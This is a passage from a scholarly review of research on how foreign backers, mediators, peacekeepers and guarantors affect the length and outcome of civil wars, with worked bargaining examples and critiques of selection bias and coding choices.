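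In an earlier article on networks of backers, published in 2012, Aydin and Regan classified each new intervention by whether it opposed an existing backer ("balancing") or joined one ("bandwagoning"). Han and Keskin report that the article found balancing prolongs wars. Aydin and Regan argue that opposing support signals a long-term commitment, so the fighters see less need for concessions and can play rival sponsors off against each other to get more aid. The article recorded balancing only as present or absent, so a war with one opposing pair of backers was coded the same as a war with ten.

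### Wars that outlast expectations

Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl's work on quagmire takes another approach to the selection problem. *Civil Wars Worldwide, 1944-2006*, a draft book chapter, defines a quagmire as a civil war that lasts significantly longer than it should have, given the conditions when it began. The theory is that foreign support acts as a subsidy, which lets both sides continue a war they would otherwise have had to end.

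Schulhofer-Wohl first predicts the length of 140 civil wars using only facts from before each war, such as the size of the country and its army, its income, and whether it had a recent civil war. The second step is to ask what explains the gap between a war's predicted and actual length. Foreign intervention belongs in this step because the course of a war affects whether outsiders join it. Including it in the prediction would confuse cause and effect, a fault that Schulhofer-Wohl finds in most earlier research, including Regan's.

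The first step shows that some wars are likely to be long before any backer arrives. A war is 45 percent more likely to continue at any given point if the country had another civil war in the previous 20 years, and 49 percent more likely if the state is more than 20 years old. (The second result may seem odd, but rebels who can start a war against a well-established state are probably stronger than most.)

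This procedure accounts only for causes of long wars that researchers can measure in advance. Suppose a war has a predicted length of seven years but lasts 15 because the rebels control dense forest, which the model leaves out. The extra eight years may count as a quagmire. If backers prefer rebels who are hard to dislodge, foreign support will be correlated with quagmire even if it does not prolong wars.

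### Backers with aims of their own

A backer may also prolong a war because it wants something that neither side is fighting for. For example, Syria supported separatists in Turkey to gain leverage in a territorial dispute with Turkey, according to *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support* (Siegel 2018). A deal that satisfied the separatists would not have settled that dispute, and Syria would have lost its leverage.

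David Cunningham's *Blocking Resolution* argues that earlier research overlooked states that intervene to pursue an independent agenda, because it assumed that states intervene either to help one side win or to bring about negotiations. A state with its own agenda makes a war harder to end because it becomes another party that has to approve any settlement. It also has less interest in approving one, since it loses less from the fighting than the local parties do and can expect to gain less from talks.

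Suppose the earlier bargaining example includes such a backer. War costs the government and the rebels 0.1 each, so peace saves them 0.2 in total. The war is worth 0.05 to the backer, because it ties down an enemy, but costs the backer 0.02. The backer will agree to peace only in return for something worth at least 0.03. If the government and the rebels can provide this, perhaps by closing the camps of exiles who attack the backer's territory, they still have 0.17 to share.

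This result depends on the backer's low costs. If the war cost the backer 0.1, as it does each local party, it would welcome peace without any payment. If the war were worth 0.25 to the backer and still cost it only 0.02, it would demand 0.23, which is more than peace saves the two local parties. A smaller demand can also block a deal if neither local party has anything the backer wants.

The backer also needs the power to stop a settlement. If it has its own troops in the country, it can keep fighting. A backer that sends only money can offer its side more to continue or threaten to cut off its funds, but the threat works only if that side has no other source of money.

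A deal is harder to reach when more parties, often called veto players, can block it. If each of two parties has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposal, and their decisions are independent, both accept 64 percent of the time. If three foreign backers with the same chance of accepting must also agree, all five accept 33 percent of the time. This overstates the difficulty because real parties can revise a rejected proposal, but a revision that wins over one party may lose another.

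Cunningham tested the argument using data on the goals of all foreign interventions in civil wars since the Second World War and Cox models of how long the wars lasted. Interventions with an independent agenda prolonged wars much more than interventions in general, so Cunningham attributes the usual finding that intervention prolongs wars to these cases.

This is arithmetically plausible. If a quarter of interventions cut the hazard of termination by 60 percent and the rest had no effect, the average reduction would be 15 percent. Someone who saw only the average might warn a government against any intervention, even though three-quarters of them would not prolong the war.

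Coding a government's aims is harder than counting its soldiers because governments hide their motives, and many have several. Siegel reports that Rwanda supported rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998 to overthrow the Congolese government, partly because it was letting Rwandan rebels use its territory. Rwanda shared the Congolese rebels' immediate goal but had its own reason for it, so a coder could defend labeling its aims as either shared or independent. Hindsight may also affect the choice, since a backer that has kept a war going for 15 years seems more likely to have its own agenda than one whose side won in the first year.

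Selection could be especially strong for these backers. While a state that wants its side to win has some reason to avoid hopeless wars, one that wants to exhaust an enemy may prefer a war that looks likely to drag on. Such wars would then be long even without its support, so Cunningham's estimate would partly reflect length that the support didn't cause.

Rivalry and independent agendas probably overlap as well. A state that joins a civil war to weaken a rival has its own aim and may well belong to one of Han and Keskin's rival pairs. Han and Keskin do not control for backers' aims, so the larger effect they find for rivals could partly reflect the independent agendas Cunningham studied. The distinction matters in practice because outside monitoring of a settlement might help if the obstacle is mistrust between rivals, but it would not change the mind of a backer that benefits from the war.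 The parties would have to offer that backer something or make the war more damaging to it.

### Money, weapons and troops

Different kinds of aid may also have different effects. *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed, 2017) concentrates on fungible support, which is aid that the recipient can use in many ways. Money is the clearest example. A rebel group can spend it on weapons or wages, or its leaders can steal it, and the government cannot easily find out which. In the paper's model, the government is the side that keeps fighting, because it does not know how much the aid has strengthened the rebels.

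Uncertainty matters apart from strength. Suppose the costs of war are the same as before, foreign troops raise the rebels' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.38, and the government can see this. The rebels will accept any share above 0.28, so the government offers slightly more than that and there is no war.

If the backer sends money instead, there is a 60 percent chance that the leaders waste it, which leaves the rebels' chance of winning at 0.3, and a 40 percent chance that they spend it well and raise it to 0.5. The average is again 0.38. These are the weak and strong rebels of the first bargaining example. The safe offer of 0.4 leaves the government 0.6, while the low offer of 0.2 leaves it 0.64 on average. The government therefore makes the low offer, which carries a 40 percent chance of war, even though the money makes the rebels no stronger on average than the troops would have.

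This kind of uncertainty could help explain why wars go on for years, since each new payment gives the government something new to guess about. Foreign troops are also somewhat unpredictable, because the government that sent them may withdraw them, but they are easier to count.

In the data, conflicts in which rebels received money or weapons were less likely to end. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of the article for a general audience, puts the effect of money at more than a factor of two compared with other kinds of support. It also reports that the link between this fungible support and longer wars appeared in all three of the article's statistical approaches. Other kinds of support for rebels had either no such effect or the opposite one.

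That contrast is some evidence for the uncertainty argument over the simpler explanation that outside money makes war cheaper for the rebels, and so makes them less willing to settle even if the government knows exactly how they spend it. Free training or a safe base across the border also makes war cheaper, so if cost were all that mattered, these should prolong wars too. The comparison is imperfect, because money may cover far more of the rebels' costs than a base does.

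Weapons fit the argument less well than money. Sawyer and colleagues class both as highly fungible, and rebels can sell or store weapons, but a government can judge a shipment of rifles more easily than a bank transfer. The Peace Science Digest summary uses weapons as its example of support whose effect is clear. The difference matters because weapons are the most common form of foreign support.

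Civil wars last longer when foreign troops support the government and are shorter when they support the rebels. The finding on rebel support agrees with that of Collier and colleagues. Gent argues that outsiders mostly help governments that are close to defeat, which could explain why wars last longer with troops on the government's side, because a rescue prolongs a war that the rebels were about to win.

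Backers choose what kind of aid to send, which creates another selection problem. A state that expects its side to win soon may send troops to finish the war, while one that expects a long struggle, or wants to hide its role, may prefer to send money. Money would then be correlated with long wars and troops with short ones, even if neither affected how long the wars lasted.

### What the rebels are fighting for

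Siegel's dissertation provides evidence that the kind of aid rebels get varies with their aims and with their backer's relative strength. It uses data from 1975 to 2009 to compare groups that want to take over the central government with separatists. Groups that want to take over the government get most of their high-intensity support, such as troops, heavy weapons and military training, from states militarily stronger than the government the rebels are fighting. Separatists tend to get low-intensity support, such as money, light weapons and access to territory, from states roughly as strong as their own government.

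This is because the two groups have to fight different kinds of war. Rebels who want the capital must defeat the government's main forces, so only a strong backer can give them a reasonable chance. Separatists can pursue their goal through a long guerrilla war in a border region. Modest aid adds little to the damage they can do in any one year, but over many years it can wear down the backer's competitor and tip an even military balance. Such a backer may give aid in order to prolong the war.

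Siegel finds that wars for control of the government last longer when the rebels receive high-intensity support from a stronger state, and that separatist wars last longer when the rebels receive low-intensity support from a state of similar strength. If this is right, the effect of money that Sawyer and colleagues found should come mainly from separatist wars.

The finding about high-intensity support is harder to reconcile with theirs, because such support includes troops, which they found to shorten wars when sent to rebels. One possible reason is that Siegel groups troops with heavy weapons and training. Far more groups receive weapons and training than troops, and that aid may keep a rebel army fighting for years, while a foreign army may end the war in weeks. Another possible reason is that foreign troops may bring quick victories mainly to separatists, as the Indian army did in East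 Pakistan, where the rebels needed to expel the government from only part of the country.

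## Evidence on neutral intervention by peacekeepers, mediators and guarantors

The evidence on outsiders who favour neither side looks contradictory. Regan's 2002 study implies that neutral intervention prolongs wars more than biased intervention does, although the estimate is based on only 50 neutral cases. Later studies link mediation and even-handed United Nations (UN) resolutions to shorter wars, and peacekeeping to longer-lasting peace.

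Most of the contradiction comes from differences in what each study counted as neutral. Regan left out mediation, so a neutral case was one in which an outsider used force or resources without favouring a side. Such aid could well prolong a war. In the earlier bargaining example, an outsider that covers 0.08 of each side's costs shrinks the bargaining range from 0.2 to 0.04 while treating both sides alike. A mediator doesn't cover either side's costs, and a force stationed between two armies may raise them.

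Regan and Aydin added mediation to a model of military and economic intervention. *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (Gilligan and Sergenti, 2008) examined UN missions. *UN Peacekeeping Stance and Civil Conflict Duration* (Pan, 2026), a master's thesis at Duke University, used the wording of Security Council resolutions. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) studied outsiders' promises to protect both warring sides as they carry out a peace deal.

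| Study | Neutral action | Stage of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Regan | Military or economic intervention that favours neither side | During the fighting |
| Regan and Aydin | Mediation | During the fighting |
| Gilligan and Sergenti | UN missions | During the fighting and after it, analysed separately |
| Pan | Security Council resolutions that favour neither side | During the fighting |
| Walter | Promises to protect both sides | While the parties conclude a deal and disarm |

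### Mediation

Regan and Aydin argue that earlier studies found intervention to be harmful partly because they left out diplomacy. They see mediation as the key to solving the strategic problems that stop the parties from settling. Their model also lets the effect of each intervention fade over time. In a hypothetical case, if a round of mediation raised a war's monthly chance of ending from 1 to 2 percent and this effect halved every six months, the chance would be 1.5 percent after six months and 1.25 percent after a year.

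A study by Regan linked intervention in general to longer wars. A later study found that mediation has a "dramatic effect" on the expected length of a war, and that economic interventions could also shorten wars after controlling for diplomacy.

A change like this can occur if mediators tend to be absent from the wars in which outsiders use economic measures. Suppose a war lasts eight years without outsiders, economic intervention shortens it by one year, and mediation shortens it by four. Mediators go to 60 percent of the wars without economic intervention but only 20 percent of the wars with it. Wars without economic intervention would then last 5.6 years on average, and wars with it 6.2. In a study that ignored mediation, economic intervention would appear to lengthen wars by 0.6 years. Regan and Aydin also changed how they modelled time, which may have affected the new estimate too.

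The estimate for mediation has its own selection problem, because mediators usually need the parties' consent. If Zartman is right about ripeness, parties accept serious mediation when they already want a way out. In a hypothetical case, 40 percent of wars between such parties end within a year, compared with 5 percent of other wars, and mediation has no effect on either rate. If mediators work only in the first group, mediation will seem to make peace within a year eight times as likely. The bias could also run the other way, since governments may call in mediators when every simpler remedy has failed.

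### Peacekeepers after a war and during one

The evidence on peacekeeping is strongest for missions that arrive after the fighting has stopped. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, reports an estimate by Virginia Page Fortna that UN missions cut the risk of peace breaking down by about 50 percent between the end of the Cold War and 1999. If the risk without peacekeepers were 10 percent a year, halving it would raise the share of post-war periods that stay peaceful for five years from 59 to 77 percent.

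The UN does not send missions at random, and scholars disagree about which way this biases the results. *Pitfalls and Prospects in the Peacekeeping Literature* (Fortna and Howard 2008) cites Timothy Carter's argument that the UN picks cases in which it is likely to succeed, which would make peacekeepers look more effective than they are. Fortna finds that peacekeepers go to the most difficult cases, so their real effect may be larger than a simple comparison shows.

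Gilligan and Sergenti tried to deal with selection by matching each country that received a mission with one that did not but was otherwise similar beforehand, then comparing what happened next. If the two were equally likely to receive a mission, which one did was due to chance, and the comparison works like a small experiment.

In *A Matching Guide*, Leavitt and Miratrix use Gilligan and Sergenti's post-war data to teach matching. They match countries on the last war's death toll and length, population, ethnic divisions, mountainous terrain, army size, income, level of democracy and region. One of their simpler procedures pairs Sierra Leone, which had a UN mission, with Niger, which did not. Both are in sub-Saharan Africa and had the same democracy score.

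Good matches are scarce in the data, which contain 19 countries with a mission and 68 without. Under the guide's strictest procedure, five of the 19 have no acceptable match and 36 of the 68 go unused, which leaves about as much information as 17 matched pairs. Gilligan and Sergenti used a different procedure that could match one country to several others, but they had the same countries to choose from.

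Researchers who used matching found that UN missions sent after a war made peace last longer, while missions sent during a war had no causal effect on whether it ended. But matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. Peacekeepers normally need the host government's consent, and a government that invites them may be more willing to keep the peace than one that refuses. None of the variables in the guide measures that willingness.

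The difference between the two stages makes sense if peacekeepers mainly help with the commitment problem. After a ceasefire, they can monitor both armies and reassure each side that the other is keeping its word. During a war, there may be no agreement to monitor. But finding no effect in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none, and recording only whether a mission was present makes a few dozen observers count the same as a force of 15,000.

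In later research that measured the number of peacekeepers, Jacob Kathman and Michelle Benson found that a large enough force shortens the time to a negotiated settlement, as Benson explains in the University at Buffalo's *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions* (2019). They argue that larger forces can separate the armies, monitor each side and offer more believable protection. This does not necessarily contradict Gilligan and Sergenti, because a typical mission may be too small to achieve what a large one can. The result may also reflect timing, because the UN relies on member states to volunteer troops, and they may be more willing to do so when a settlement is close.

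A comparison within one war avoids some of these difficulties because the country and its history stay the same. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder, a co-author of a book on peacekeeping during civil wars reported that the same war was less violent when more peacekeepers were present. However, this is evidence about violence rather than duration, and a less violent war can last longer.

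The political scientists Michael Greig and Paul Diehl found that peacekeepers did not improve the chances of successful diplomacy in civil wars, and reduced them in wars between states, according to the University of Illinois. They point to Cyprus, where peacekeepers were still deployed almost half a century after they first arrived. Zartman's theory suggests that this happens because a force that makes a stalemate tolerable also removes a reason to negotiate. By contrast, two other studies that Pan reviews find that mediation and peacekeeping reinforce each other. Mediators help the parties reach a deal, and peacekeepers make it safer to carry out.

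*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård 2019) estimates the combined effect of missions on the outbreak, escalation, continuation and recurrence of conflict. In its simulations, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013 would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds. The simulations use statistical estimates from past missions, so any selection bias in those estimates also affects the two-thirds figure.

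Recent work also finds drawbacks to peacekeeping. Zeng (2025), in *In Search of Lost Peace*, a working paper on Africa, matched the locations of peacekeepers to records of violence. Conflict became and stayed less likely where peacekeepers deployed, but deaths from conflict rose in the long run after a phased withdrawal. J. Hartwig, in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, warns about missions that side with the government. According to Pan's summary, such missions can break up the order that rebels had established in their territory and so cause new instability.

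### The stance of Security Council resolutions

The Security Council often takes sides in its statements, despite the UN's reputation for neutrality. For example, it deplored abuses by militias and foreign armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo (Resolution 1635) and expressed "grave concern" that Sudan's government had not done enough to protect civilians in Darfur (Resolution 1564).

Pan gives each conflict a score based on such statements. Support for the government or criticism of the rebels raises the score, while support for the rebels or criticism of the government lowers it. A score of zero counts as neutral only if the council took a position. The council did so in only 52 of 210 conflicts from 1946 to 2015. It leaned towards the government in 33 of these, towards the rebels in six and towards neither in 13.

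In a model without control variables, each point away from zero is associated with a 38 percent lower hazard of the war ending in the following year. After Pan controls for factors such as conflict intensity and rebel strength, the reduction is 30 percent and only marginally significant. When Pan tests the two directions separately with these controls, neither a lean towards the government nor a lean towards the rebels has a significant effect.

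These figures compare neutral resolutions with one-sided ones. Even a one-sided resolution looks helpful compared with silence. In the model without controls, a conflict with one neutral resolution ended at about twice the rate of a conflict the council ignored, and a conflict with one resolution favouring a side ended at a rate about 23 percent higher than an ignored one. So the thesis does not show that a war would end sooner if the council said nothing than if it condemned one side once.

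The estimates are also fragile because the council leaned towards the rebels in only six conflicts, so one or two could decide the result. When Pan separates support from criticism, statements supporting the rebels are associated with earlier endings, whereas in the model without controls a lean towards the rebels was associated with later endings.

Pan rightly describes the findings as correlations, not proof of cause. The neutral group includes conflicts in which the council supported both sides' efforts towards a ceasefire, and the council may have been even-handed there because peace was already near. It is also likely to condemn rebels who massacre civilians and reject every offer, and wars against such rebels may be long whatever the council says. Measuring the council's stance a year before the outcome only partly solves this problem.

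Finally, peacekeepers may not act on the ground as the resolutions state. Pan finds that the council was less likely to send troops when it had taken a side, and that wars with deployments ended sooner. Deployments could therefore explain part of the association between neutrality and shorter wars, since the parties may be more willing to accept foreign soldiers from an organisation that has not condemned them.

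### Guarantees for sides that must disarm

Walter reports that between 1940 and 1990, negotiation settled 55 percent of wars between states but only 20 percent of civil wars. The parties held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars in the study. Nearly all of these negotiations produced at least a draft ceasefire, but only eight led to a lasting settlement.

Walter attributes this to the commitment problem that disarmament creates. Disarming in stages only postpones the problem, because one side will still reach a point where it can no longer defend itself. Even a plan that is 95 percent safe may not be good enough when the other 5 percent means annihilation. New courts and a new national army can't reassure anyone at first, because they are untested and their staff come from the two warring sides.

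An outsider can change this by threatening to punish whoever breaks the deal. In the earlier example, the government can take back the rebels' share of 0.3 once they disarm. If a guarantor would respond by imposing a loss of 0.6, the government expects to gain by cheating only if it thinks the guarantor is less than 50 percent likely to act. So the guarantee depends on the outsider's credibility as much as on its strength.

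According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish either side, and a way to show its resolve, such as troops stationed where the armies assemble. Walter treats a public promise as a weak guarantee, at least 500 soldiers as a moderate one and at least 10,000 as a strong one. In Sudan, the Anya Nya rebels delayed signing the 1972 peace agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety. In Angola in the 1990s, UNITA refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

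Walter reports that negotiations always succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the deal and usually failed when none did. But guarantors may choose deals that are likely to hold anyway. Suppose half of all draft deals are sound, with a 90 percent chance of lasting, and half are shaky, with a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that outsiders guarantee 80 percent of the sound deals and 10 percent of the shaky ones, and that their guarantees have no effect. About 81 percent of the guaranteed deals would still last, compared with about 25 percent of the others.

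This would not by itself produce a perfect record for guarantees, but with at most eight successes, chance could explain the rest. Walter's coding also makes a perfect record more likely. Walter writes in a note that massive ground forces counted as a guarantee "if they brought peace to an otherwise war-torn state", so a large force that failed to bring peace might not have counted. Some of the successes are also open to dispute. Walter lists Lebanon's war of 1975–76 as successfully settled, but most histories treat it as the opening phase of a war that lasted until 1990.

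The cases from Sudan and Angola are more persuasive evidence that fear of disarmament was an obstacle, because the rebels themselves asked for protection before they would sign or disarm. Walter does not claim that a guarantee can end a war that the parties still prefer to peace.

### Why a biased mediator may be easier to believe

Walter's guarantor has to enforce the deal against both sides, but its promise is more believable if it has its own interests in the country, such as colonial ties, investments or an alliance. Similarly, in Andrew Kydd's 2003 model of mediation, which Pan summarises, a mediator may have to favour one side for that side to trust its advice.

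In the earlier example of weak and strong rebels, a government that thinks the rebels are 60 percent likely to be weak makes the low offer of 0.2 instead of the safe offer of 0.4, and so runs a 40 percent risk of war.

Now a mediator learns, with 90 percent confidence, whether the rebels are strong or weak. A mediator who cares only about peace will always report that they are strong, because the higher offer never leads to war. The government knows this and ignores the report. A mediator who shares the government's interests will report that the rebels are weak when the evidence points that way, because the low offer is then worth 0.76 to the government and the high one only 0.6. When such a mediator warns that the rebels are strong, the government has reason to believe the warning and make the higher offer. The risk of war drops from 40 percent to about 6 percent.

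The mediator must favour the side it advises. A friend of the rebels would also say they were strong whether or not they were, so the government would learn nothing. The mediator must also not mind war too much. In this example, it honestly reports that the rebels are weak only if its loss from a war would be less than 1.6 times its gain from the government holding the whole prize. A government ally desperate for peace would be no more believable than a neutral mediator.

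Kydd's argument concerns private information, and a mediator who solves that problem may do nothing about disarmament. Other research in Pan's review identifies further advantages of outsiders with a stake in the conflict. They may work harder for a settlement, and their ties to one side give them something to withhold if that side refuses to compromise. One study finds that strong bias can also convince the other side that the outsider is willing to use force.

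Stephen Gent and Megan Shannon argue that bias has a drawback, because the parties grant an outsider binding powers, such as the right to arbitrate, only if they see it as impartial. In the example, the government's friend could persuade the government to offer 0.4, but the rebels would be unlikely to let that friend decide their share.

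## Statistical studies of who wins and whether wars end in settlement

Backers usually join a civil war to influence who wins. Studies of duration can't show whether backers succeed, because these studies count every kind of ending as the same event. They can also miss a large effect of support if that support speeds up one kind of ending and slows down another.

### Competing risks

Each way a war can end has its own yearly rate. Statisticians call these competing risks because whichever ending comes first rules out the others. Suppose that without outside support, the yearly chance of a government victory is 5 percent, of a rebel victory 2 percent, and of a settlement 3 percent. The hazard of termination, or the chance that the war ends in a given year, is the sum of the three, 10 percent, so the average war lasts ten years. Each ending's share of wars is its rate divided by that sum. The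 table adds two hypothetical cases in which the government has outside support.

| Outside support | Yearly chance of government victory / rebel victory / settlement | Average length | Share of wars: government wins / rebels win / settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% / 2% / 3% | 10 years | 50% / 20% / 30% |
| For a government that then stops negotiating | 8% / 1% / 1% | 10 years | 80% / 10% / 10% |
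| For a government that negotiates as before | 15% / 2% / 3% | 5 years | 75% / 10% / 15% |

In the second row, support makes a government victory much more likely and a settlement much less likely but leaves the average length of the war unchanged, so a study of duration would find no effect.

In the third row, the yearly chance of a settlement is the same as without support, but only half as many wars end in one because the government often wins first. So a finding that support brings settlement "sooner" or "later" is not enough to tell how many wars will settle.

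A competing-risks model estimates the rate of each outcome separately. When estimating the settlement rate, it counts a war that ended in victory as not yet settled, just like a war still going when the data end. This works only if wars that ended in victory were as likely to settle as other wars under the same measured conditions. That is doubtful, because a side close to defeat may be the most eager to settle.

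### How support changes the speed of each ending

In *Third-Party Intervention and the Civil War Process*, Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce (2008) used this method, with the same three endings, to study civil wars from 1816 to 1997. They found that intervention shortens the time until the side that receives it wins, whether that side is the government or the rebels.

Their result on settlement is harder to interpret. They write that interventions "on both the government and opposition sides" lengthen the time until a negotiated settlement, which could mean that help for either side delays a settlement, or that only help for both at once does. Linebarger and Enterline's chapter in Mason and Mitchell supports the second reading, and Enterline worked on both texts. According to the chapter, support for the government makes a settlement quicker and more likely, support for the rebels makes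 a rebel victory more likely, and support for both sides makes a settlement less likely.

On that reading, the result for two-sided support matches the formal models, in which rival backers keep both sides from losing. It is also evidence against the hope that balanced foreign support will push the parties into talks. The selection problem applies to these estimates too.

Other research has found different effects on settlement. According to Linebarger and Enterline, a 1999 study by David Mason and colleagues found that intervention made settlement less likely whichever side received it, although this effect weakened with time and reversed in very long wars. Elsewhere in the chapter, they cite the same study as evidence that international intervention is good at producing settlements. The two descriptions are compatible only if the second refers to very long wars.

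The most concrete effect sizes come from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. *Limited Intervention* (Watts, Johnston et al., 2018) analysed 250 conflicts and dozens of foreign military interventions. It found that foreign troops help prevent the defeat of the government they support but do not on average raise its chances of outright victory, regardless of their number. Interventions with at least 1,000 soldiers roughly double the probability of a negotiated settlement, and larger forces raise it further, with diminishing returns. Wars with intervention last about 50 to 60 percent longer than wars without it.

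These averages imply different changes in each yearly rate. Suppose that intervention makes wars 55 percent longer, leaves the government's share of victories unchanged and doubles the share of settlements. If the rates are constant over time, the government's chance of winning in any given year falls by about 35 percent, while the yearly chance of a settlement rises by about 29 percent. The government wins as often as before but takes longer to do it. (The calculation is rough, because the doubling applies only to interventions above 1,000 soldiers.)

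The RAND result conflicts with Balch-Lindsay and colleagues' finding that the backed side wins sooner. The older wars in their sample may explain some of the difference, since nineteenth-century civil wars probably included more set-piece campaigns between regular armies, which a foreign army can decide. The RAND average may also combine wars in which foreign troops made victory more likely with wars in which they made it less likely.

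Although Watts and colleagues found that governments win no more often with foreign troops, the troops may still help by turning likely defeats into settlements. For this reason *Limited Intervention* counts as favourable both a government victory and a settlement that the government accepts. By that standard, intervention usually makes a favourable outcome more likely, but in difficult wars a small intervention is still likely to fail.

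### Why help for governments seems to achieve less

Most studies find that foreign support makes rebels more likely to win, and far fewer find the same for governments. This may be partly because aid adds proportionally more to a weak force. Selection may be another reason. Stephen Gent argued in a 2008 article that backers intervene where force will make the most difference, which would lead them to help governments that are in trouble and rebels that have a real chance of winning.

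Comparing win rates can make aid look harmful if backers mainly help governments that face strong rebels. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, the rebels are weak in 60, and the government wins 80 percent of those. In the other 40 the rebels are strong, and the government wins 30 percent of the time without a backer and 50 percent with one. Backers help the government in 20 of those 40 wars and in none of the others. Governments with help then win half their wars, while governments without help win about 68 percent, even though aid raised the chance of victory by 20 percentage points in the wars where governments received it.

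For rebels, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Suppose that 40 strong rebel groups each have a 40 percent chance of winning, and 60 weak groups each have a 5 percent chance. If backers help 20 of the strong groups and the aid has no effect, the groups with help still win 40 percent of their wars, while all the others win about 14 percent. The aid therefore appears to have nearly tripled the rebels' chances of winning.

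Selection alone could therefore produce the usual contrast between the two kinds of support. But the bias for rebels may be smaller than in the example. Research by Idean Salehyan and colleagues, which Linebarger and Enterline cite, suggests that the strongest groups are unlikely to seek outside help.

#### Strong rebels and weak rebels

*The conditional impact of military intervention on internal armed conflict outcomes* (Sullivan and Karreth 2015) argues that the contrast is real but has a different cause. Foreign troops are good at conventional fighting, so they should help a side win only if it mainly lacks conventional strength. Rebels nearly always lack it, but a government facing a small guerrilla force usually does not. Such a government more often struggles to find the rebels and to persuade villagers to inform on them, and more foreign troops may help little with either.

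Their data on internal conflicts from 1945 to 2010 fit this argument. Direct intervention for rebels had large effects on the outcome, and the result held across different tests. Intervention for the government improved its chances only when the rebels' fighting capacity at least matched the state's.

This is better evidence than a simple average because it compares governments that face rebels of similar strength, which removes part of the bias in the example above. The finding that aid doesn't help against weak rebels is less certain. If Gent is right, backers seldom help governments in that position, so there are few cases to study, and those wars may have been difficult in ways the data don't show. A government with an 85 percent chance of a favourable outcome can also gain at most 15 percentage points, which a small sample could easily miss.

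Outside support can also hurt the side it is meant to help. Linebarger and Enterline describe work by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found that intervention on the government's side is counterproductive because the population sees it as illegitimate and gives more support to the rebels. On the rebel side, Clayton Thyne found an exception in support from particularly weak states, which greatly reduced the rebels' chances of success. This might also reflect selection, if rebels accept a weak backer only when no stronger state will support them.

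#### What foreign troops cannot replace

Sullivan and Karreth's argument fits with research on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to raise taxes, administer its territory and enforce its decisions. Linebarger and Enterline list a 2004 article by Karl DeRouen and David Sobek among the studies that link the length and outcome of civil wars to state capacity. A foreign army can replace missing troops within weeks, but it can't quickly build a working tax office or a police force that people trust. *Limited Intervention* notes that capable institutions usually take decades to develop.

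State capacity also complicates estimates of intervention's effect. Weak states are more likely to need rescue and probably more likely to lose, so a study that omits capacity will wrongly attribute some of their defeats to outside support. United Nations missions may also look less useful than they are unless researchers compare states of similar capacity.

Large deployments also create political problems. *Limited Intervention* describes how a government that feels sure of foreign protection may refuse concessions, while the backer loses leverage because its prestige depends on that government's survival. In South Vietnam, the United States could not get the Saigon government to carry out the political reforms on which American strategy relied. Yet the size of a force may be a result of the war's difficulty as well as a cause of it. The American interventions in Vietnam and Afghanistan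 both began small and grew as the local ally faltered, so comparing large and small deployments will tend to make the large ones look less effective than they are.

#### Adding strength or imposing costs

Backers can also help a side without making it stronger. Benjamin Jones's 2017 article *Altering Capabilities or Imposing Costs?* is about how the choice between these two strategies affects the way civil wars end.

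The earlier bargaining example shows why the choice could matter. There, an ally that strengthened the government moved the bargaining range from 0.2–0.4 down to 0–0.2 without widening it. If the ally instead imposes a further cost of 0.1 on the rebels, perhaps by cutting off their trade, the range widens to 0.1–0.4. The government can get better terms, and both sides would accept a wider range of deals.

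Strengthening one side should therefore mainly change who wins, while increasing the losses from continued fighting should do more to encourage settlement. But this assumes that the losses fall on people who can stop the war. A blockade that starves villagers but not commanders may not widen the range of settlements both sides would accept. Many interventions also affect both strength and losses, as when air strikes destroy a rebel group's tanks and its income, so the two effects are hard to separate in data.

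### What counts as a settlement

All these findings depend on how researchers classify the end of a war. Many count a war as settled if the sides signed an agreement. Fearon and Laitin argue that this is misleading, because a thoroughly beaten side may still sign one. Researchers always list Guatemala's civil war as a negotiated settlement because it ended in 1996 with a UN-sponsored peace accord. By then the army had almost completely crushed the guerrillas. They had fought to overthrow the state but received minor concessions, many of which the government never carried out.

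Fearon and Laitin instead ask whether the rebels got what they fought for. For rebels who want to control the central government, a settlement means that the two sides share major political or military posts. For separatists, it means regional political institutions that the rebels or their allies run. A separatist group that drives the army out and holds its territory counts as a winner, even if the government's forces remain intact elsewhere.

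| How the war ended | Wars for the central government | Separatist wars |
|---|---|---|
| Government victory, with little or nothing for the rebels | 31 (44%) | 23 (48%) |
| Minor concessions to the rebels | 9 (13%) | 6 (12%) |
| Power-sharing or regional self-government by agreement | 9 (13%) | 11 (23%) |
| Rebel victory by force | 17 (24%) | 8 (17%) |
| Foreign forces suppressed the fighting | 4 (6%) | None |
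| All finished wars | 70 | 48 |

Wars for control of the central government rarely end in power-sharing, and at least three of the nine cases (Laos after 1962, Zimbabwe after 1979 and Cambodia after 1991) later gave way to control by one side. Rebels took power in about one in four of these wars, and improved their position in more than one in three if power-sharing counts as a gain. Separatists won self-government, by force or by agreement, in 40 percent of their wars. Negotiated autonomy has become more common since the Cold War, but there is no strong evidence that power-sharing in central government has.

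The choice of definition can more than double the number of settlements. Under Roy Licklider's earlier definition, a war ends in a settlement if the violence stops while both sides still have significant military strength. Fearon and Laitin point out that, by this standard, every separatist war the government did not win outright ended in a settlement. That would make 25 of the 48, compared with 11 by their own count.

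The definition of a settlement can also change the apparent effect of intervention. If a foreign army helps a government defeat its rebels, and the surviving rebels then sign an accord in return for an amnesty, a researcher who counts any signed accord as a settlement will record that support for the government led to one. Fearon and Laitin would record a government victory with some concessions, as they do for Mozambique in 1992. Some of the association between support for governments and negotiated settlement could therefore come from government victories that were followed by a signed accord.

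Liberia is an example of the opposite error. Charles Taylor's rebels fought until 1997, when he won an election that ended the war. The transfer of power was formally peaceful, but voters knew that Taylor could return to war if he lost, and Fearon and Laitin accept that one could regard the result as a rebel military victory.

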